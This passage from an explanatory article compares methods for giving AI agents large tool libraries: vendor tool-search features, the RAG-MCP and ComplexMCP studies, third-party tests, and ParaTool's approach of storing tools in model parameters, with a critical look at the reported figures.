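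OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a feature for GPT-5.4 and later models that still shows the model the name and description of each deferred function, so most of the tokens saved come from leaving out the parameter schema. Developers can save more by grouping functions, because the model sees only the group's name and description until it loads functions from the group. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions per group and says it trained its models mainly to search groups and MCP servers.

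### An early test of retrieval

In *RAG-MCP* (May 2025), Gan and Sun tested a simpler arrangement. Software searched an index of MCP servers for the one closest in meaning to the user's request and gave the model, Qwen-max, only that server's definition. They compared this on web search tasks with a keyword filter and with giving the model every server's definition.

| Method | Right server chosen | Average prompt tokens |
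|---|---|---|
| Every server shown | 13.62% | 2,134 |
| Keyword filter | 18.20% | 1,646 |
| Closest match only | 43.13% | 1,084 |

The token saving is 49%, slightly less than the "over 50%" in the paper's abstract. The accuracy figures don't fit the 20 trials per method that Gan and Sun report, because each trial would count for five percentage points and none of the three percentages is a multiple of five. A prompt of 2,134 tokens also has room for only about 20 tool definitions as short as ComplexMCP's, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs on lists of hundreds.

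RAG-MCP's second experiment varied the number of servers from 1 to 11,100. The paper reports success rates above 90% for positions below 30, mixed results from 31 to 70 and mostly failures beyond about 100. But it uses these numbers interchangeably for positions in the list and the length of the list. The researchers also drew the servers from a registry of about 4,400, so the longest lists must have contained repeats. RAG-MCP was an early demonstration of retrieval, but its numbers are too uncertain to show how much retrieval helps.

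### What the vendors report

Anthropic's November 2025 post compares token use with and without tool search for an agent with more than 50 tools. Without search, the tool definitions took about 72,000 tokens. With search, the search tool took 500 tokens and the three to five tools it found took about 3,000, a reduction of 95%. The total context fell from 77,000 tokens to 8,700, a reduction of 89%, although Anthropic reports 85%.

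The post also reports accuracy on internal tests with large tool libraries. With search, Claude Opus 4 improved from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 gained far fewer points because it had fewer errors to fix, but search removed a similar share of each model's errors (49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5). Anthropic does not disclose the tasks, how many there were or how many tools the agent had, so outsiders cannot check or repeat the comparison.

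OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 are easier to interpret because they come from a named benchmark. According to VentureBeat, search reduced total token use by 47% on 250 tasks from Scale's MCP Atlas, with 36 MCP servers connected and no change in accuracy. The Next Web (2026) reported the figure in March and described the test as internal. The saving looks much smaller than Anthropic's partly because OpenAI counted all the tokens used during the tasks, including those that search can't remove, while Anthropic counted what was in the context before work began.

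Microsoft has a similar feature in Foundry, its platform for building agents. Microsoft's *Tool search* reports a test based on the ToolRet collection, in which the saving grew from over 60% with 50 tools to over 97% with 1,000. On average, the top ten search results included only 40% to 46% of the needed tools, depending on the type of tool.

Uneven descriptions caused some of the failures. Microsoft let developers attach extra search terms that the model never sees, such as "dashboard data" and "SQL report" for a tool called `execute_query`. Better search text raised the agent's accuracy by about 55%, to within about 4% of its accuracy with every tool listed. If both percentages are relative, its accuracy had been only about 62% of its full-list accuracy. Microsoft doesn't say how many tasks the test included, but its admission that search remained slightly worse than the full list is fairly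 credible because it was promoting the feature.

Other companies have tested Anthropic's search and found it unreliable. Arcade.dev, which sells tools for agents, loaded 4,027 of them and tried 25 simple requests, such as sending an email to a colleague. The search returned the right tool for 14 requests (56%) when it used text patterns and 16 (64%) when it used BM25. With so few requests, the 95% interval around the lower figure runs from about 37% to 73%. Arcade has an interest in the result, but it published its code and full results, which Anthropic did not. The test checked only whether the search returned the right tool, so it doesn't show how many tasks an agent would complete.

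Stacklok, which makes a competing product called MCP Optimizer, reports a wider gap. In its test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tool 94% of the time with MCP Optimizer and 34% with Anthropic's search. Stacklok attributes the difference to retrieval, because its search found the right tool in 98% of cases and Anthropic's in 48%, but retrieval can't explain all of it. When Stacklok's search found the right tool, Claude chose it about 96% of the time. At that rate, Claude would have chosen the right tool in 46% of cases with Anthropic's search, 12 points more than it did. Something else must account for those 12 points, and a comparison run by a competitor is weak evidence about what it was.

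### When search hides a needed tool

ComplexMCP independently compares tool search with the full list. It has 47 tasks across seven simulated applications, including a messaging service, a shop and a stock-trading program. Software compares the final state of each application with the correct one, and a task fails if anything is missing or wrongly changed. The search tool used a small embedding model to find tool definitions that matched the agent's description. The table shows the results alongside Anthropic's.

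| Test | Model | Success with full list | Success with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal test | Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Anthropic's internal test | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| ComplexMCP | Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 25.5% |
| ComplexMCP | Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 36.9% |

Claude Opus 4 gained 25 points in one test and lost 16 in the other, ComplexMCP. ComplexMCP is small, so the loss amounts to about eight tasks, but both models' scores fell by similar amounts and varied little over three runs.

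Li and colleagues think search failed because the tools depend on one another. To send a message, for example, an agent may first have to turn on a network accelerator, look up the recipient's ID, lift a block on the contact and obtain permission. A model that has to search will probably look for "send message" and may never find the tool for lifting blocks, which it might have noticed in a full list. Retrieving tools once, before the agent started work, gave even worse results. Gemini completed 13.5% of the tasks with 30 tools chosen this way and 27.7% with 60.

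The search method probably mattered too. Anthropic's test used a feature built for its own models, while ComplexMCP used a general-purpose embedding model and a one-sentence description of the search tool. ComplexMCP's full list was also fairly compact, so search could help less. Search reduced Gemini's initial prompt from about 30,000 tokens to 334, but the agent made about 15 calls per task instead of 11.

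Stronger models can make up for a crude search tool by searching repeatedly. *MM-ToolSandBox* (July 2026), a benchmark of tasks involving images, gives models a simple keyword search over 511 tools. The three best models found 87% to 88% of the tools in the reference solutions. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three, searched an average of 6.3 times per task but completed only 48.8% of the tasks, so finding tools was not its main difficulty. A weaker model found 70% of the tools and would have more to gain from a better search.

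Models can also fail when they have the full list of tools. In ComplexMCP, they often failed for reasons unrelated to the list. Some paid for a shopping basket without checking whether it already contained something, and GPT-5.1, which completed only 19.1% of the tasks, tended to give up after an error it could have overcome. Three people who used the same tools through a command line, with the same documentation as the models, completed 93.6% of the tasks.

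### Storing tools in the model's parameters

Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTool*, propose removing definitions from the context altogether. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and ParaTool trains a small extra set of them for each tool. When a request arrives, the system combines the sets for the most relevant tools and adds them to the model:

θ′ = θ + Σ*ᵢ* α*ᵢ*Δθ*ᵢ*

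Here θ is the original model, Δθ*ᵢ* is the set for tool *i*, and α*ᵢ* is that tool's weight. The weights add up to 1. For the currency request, the converter might get a weight of 0.9 and the payment tool 0.1.

Training has three stages:

1. The model learns each tool separately from example calls, both with and without the documentation in the prompt.
2. A small network learns to assign the weights by predicting which tool comes next.
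3. The tools' parameters get further training in combination, as the agent will use them.

The table gives the percentage of StableToolBench tasks completed and the percentage of correct answers in the largest group of live BFCL items, where the model chooses among several functions.

| Model and benchmark | Definitions in prompt | Definitions and examples in prompt | ParaTool |
|---|---|---|---|
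| Llama-3.1-8B, StableToolBench | 56.1 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StableToolBench | 58.1 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BFCL | 71.2 | 73.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | 75.3 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ParaTool did best in every row, beating a prompt with examples by 1 to 9 points. On StableToolBench, it also needed about 92% less computation than prompts containing both tool definitions and examples. Those prompts sometimes included many examples per tool, so the saving over definitions alone would be smaller.

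These savings require preparing each tool in advance. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate an average of 75 examples per tool for StableToolBench, or roughly 157,000 in all, and 20 per tool for BFCL. By a rough calculation, each tool also adds at least 9 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, so the added parameters for all 2,098 StableToolBench tools would total more than twice the size of the model. Most of them can stay in storage until a request needs them.

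ParaTool cannot use a tool it hasn't been trained on. Adding a tool requires generating examples, training parameters for it and probably repeating some of the joint training, which improved accuracy by 27.4% in a BFCL test. The developer also needs access to the model's parameters, so ParaTool can't be used with models available only through a provider's service. Yu and colleagues say the weighting network may still confuse tools with similar schemas.

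ParaTool therefore suits a fixed set of heavily used tools better than a changing registry. If the currency server began to require `rate_type`, the converter's parameters would need retraining, whereas a developer using on-demand search could correct the definition and the next request would use it.
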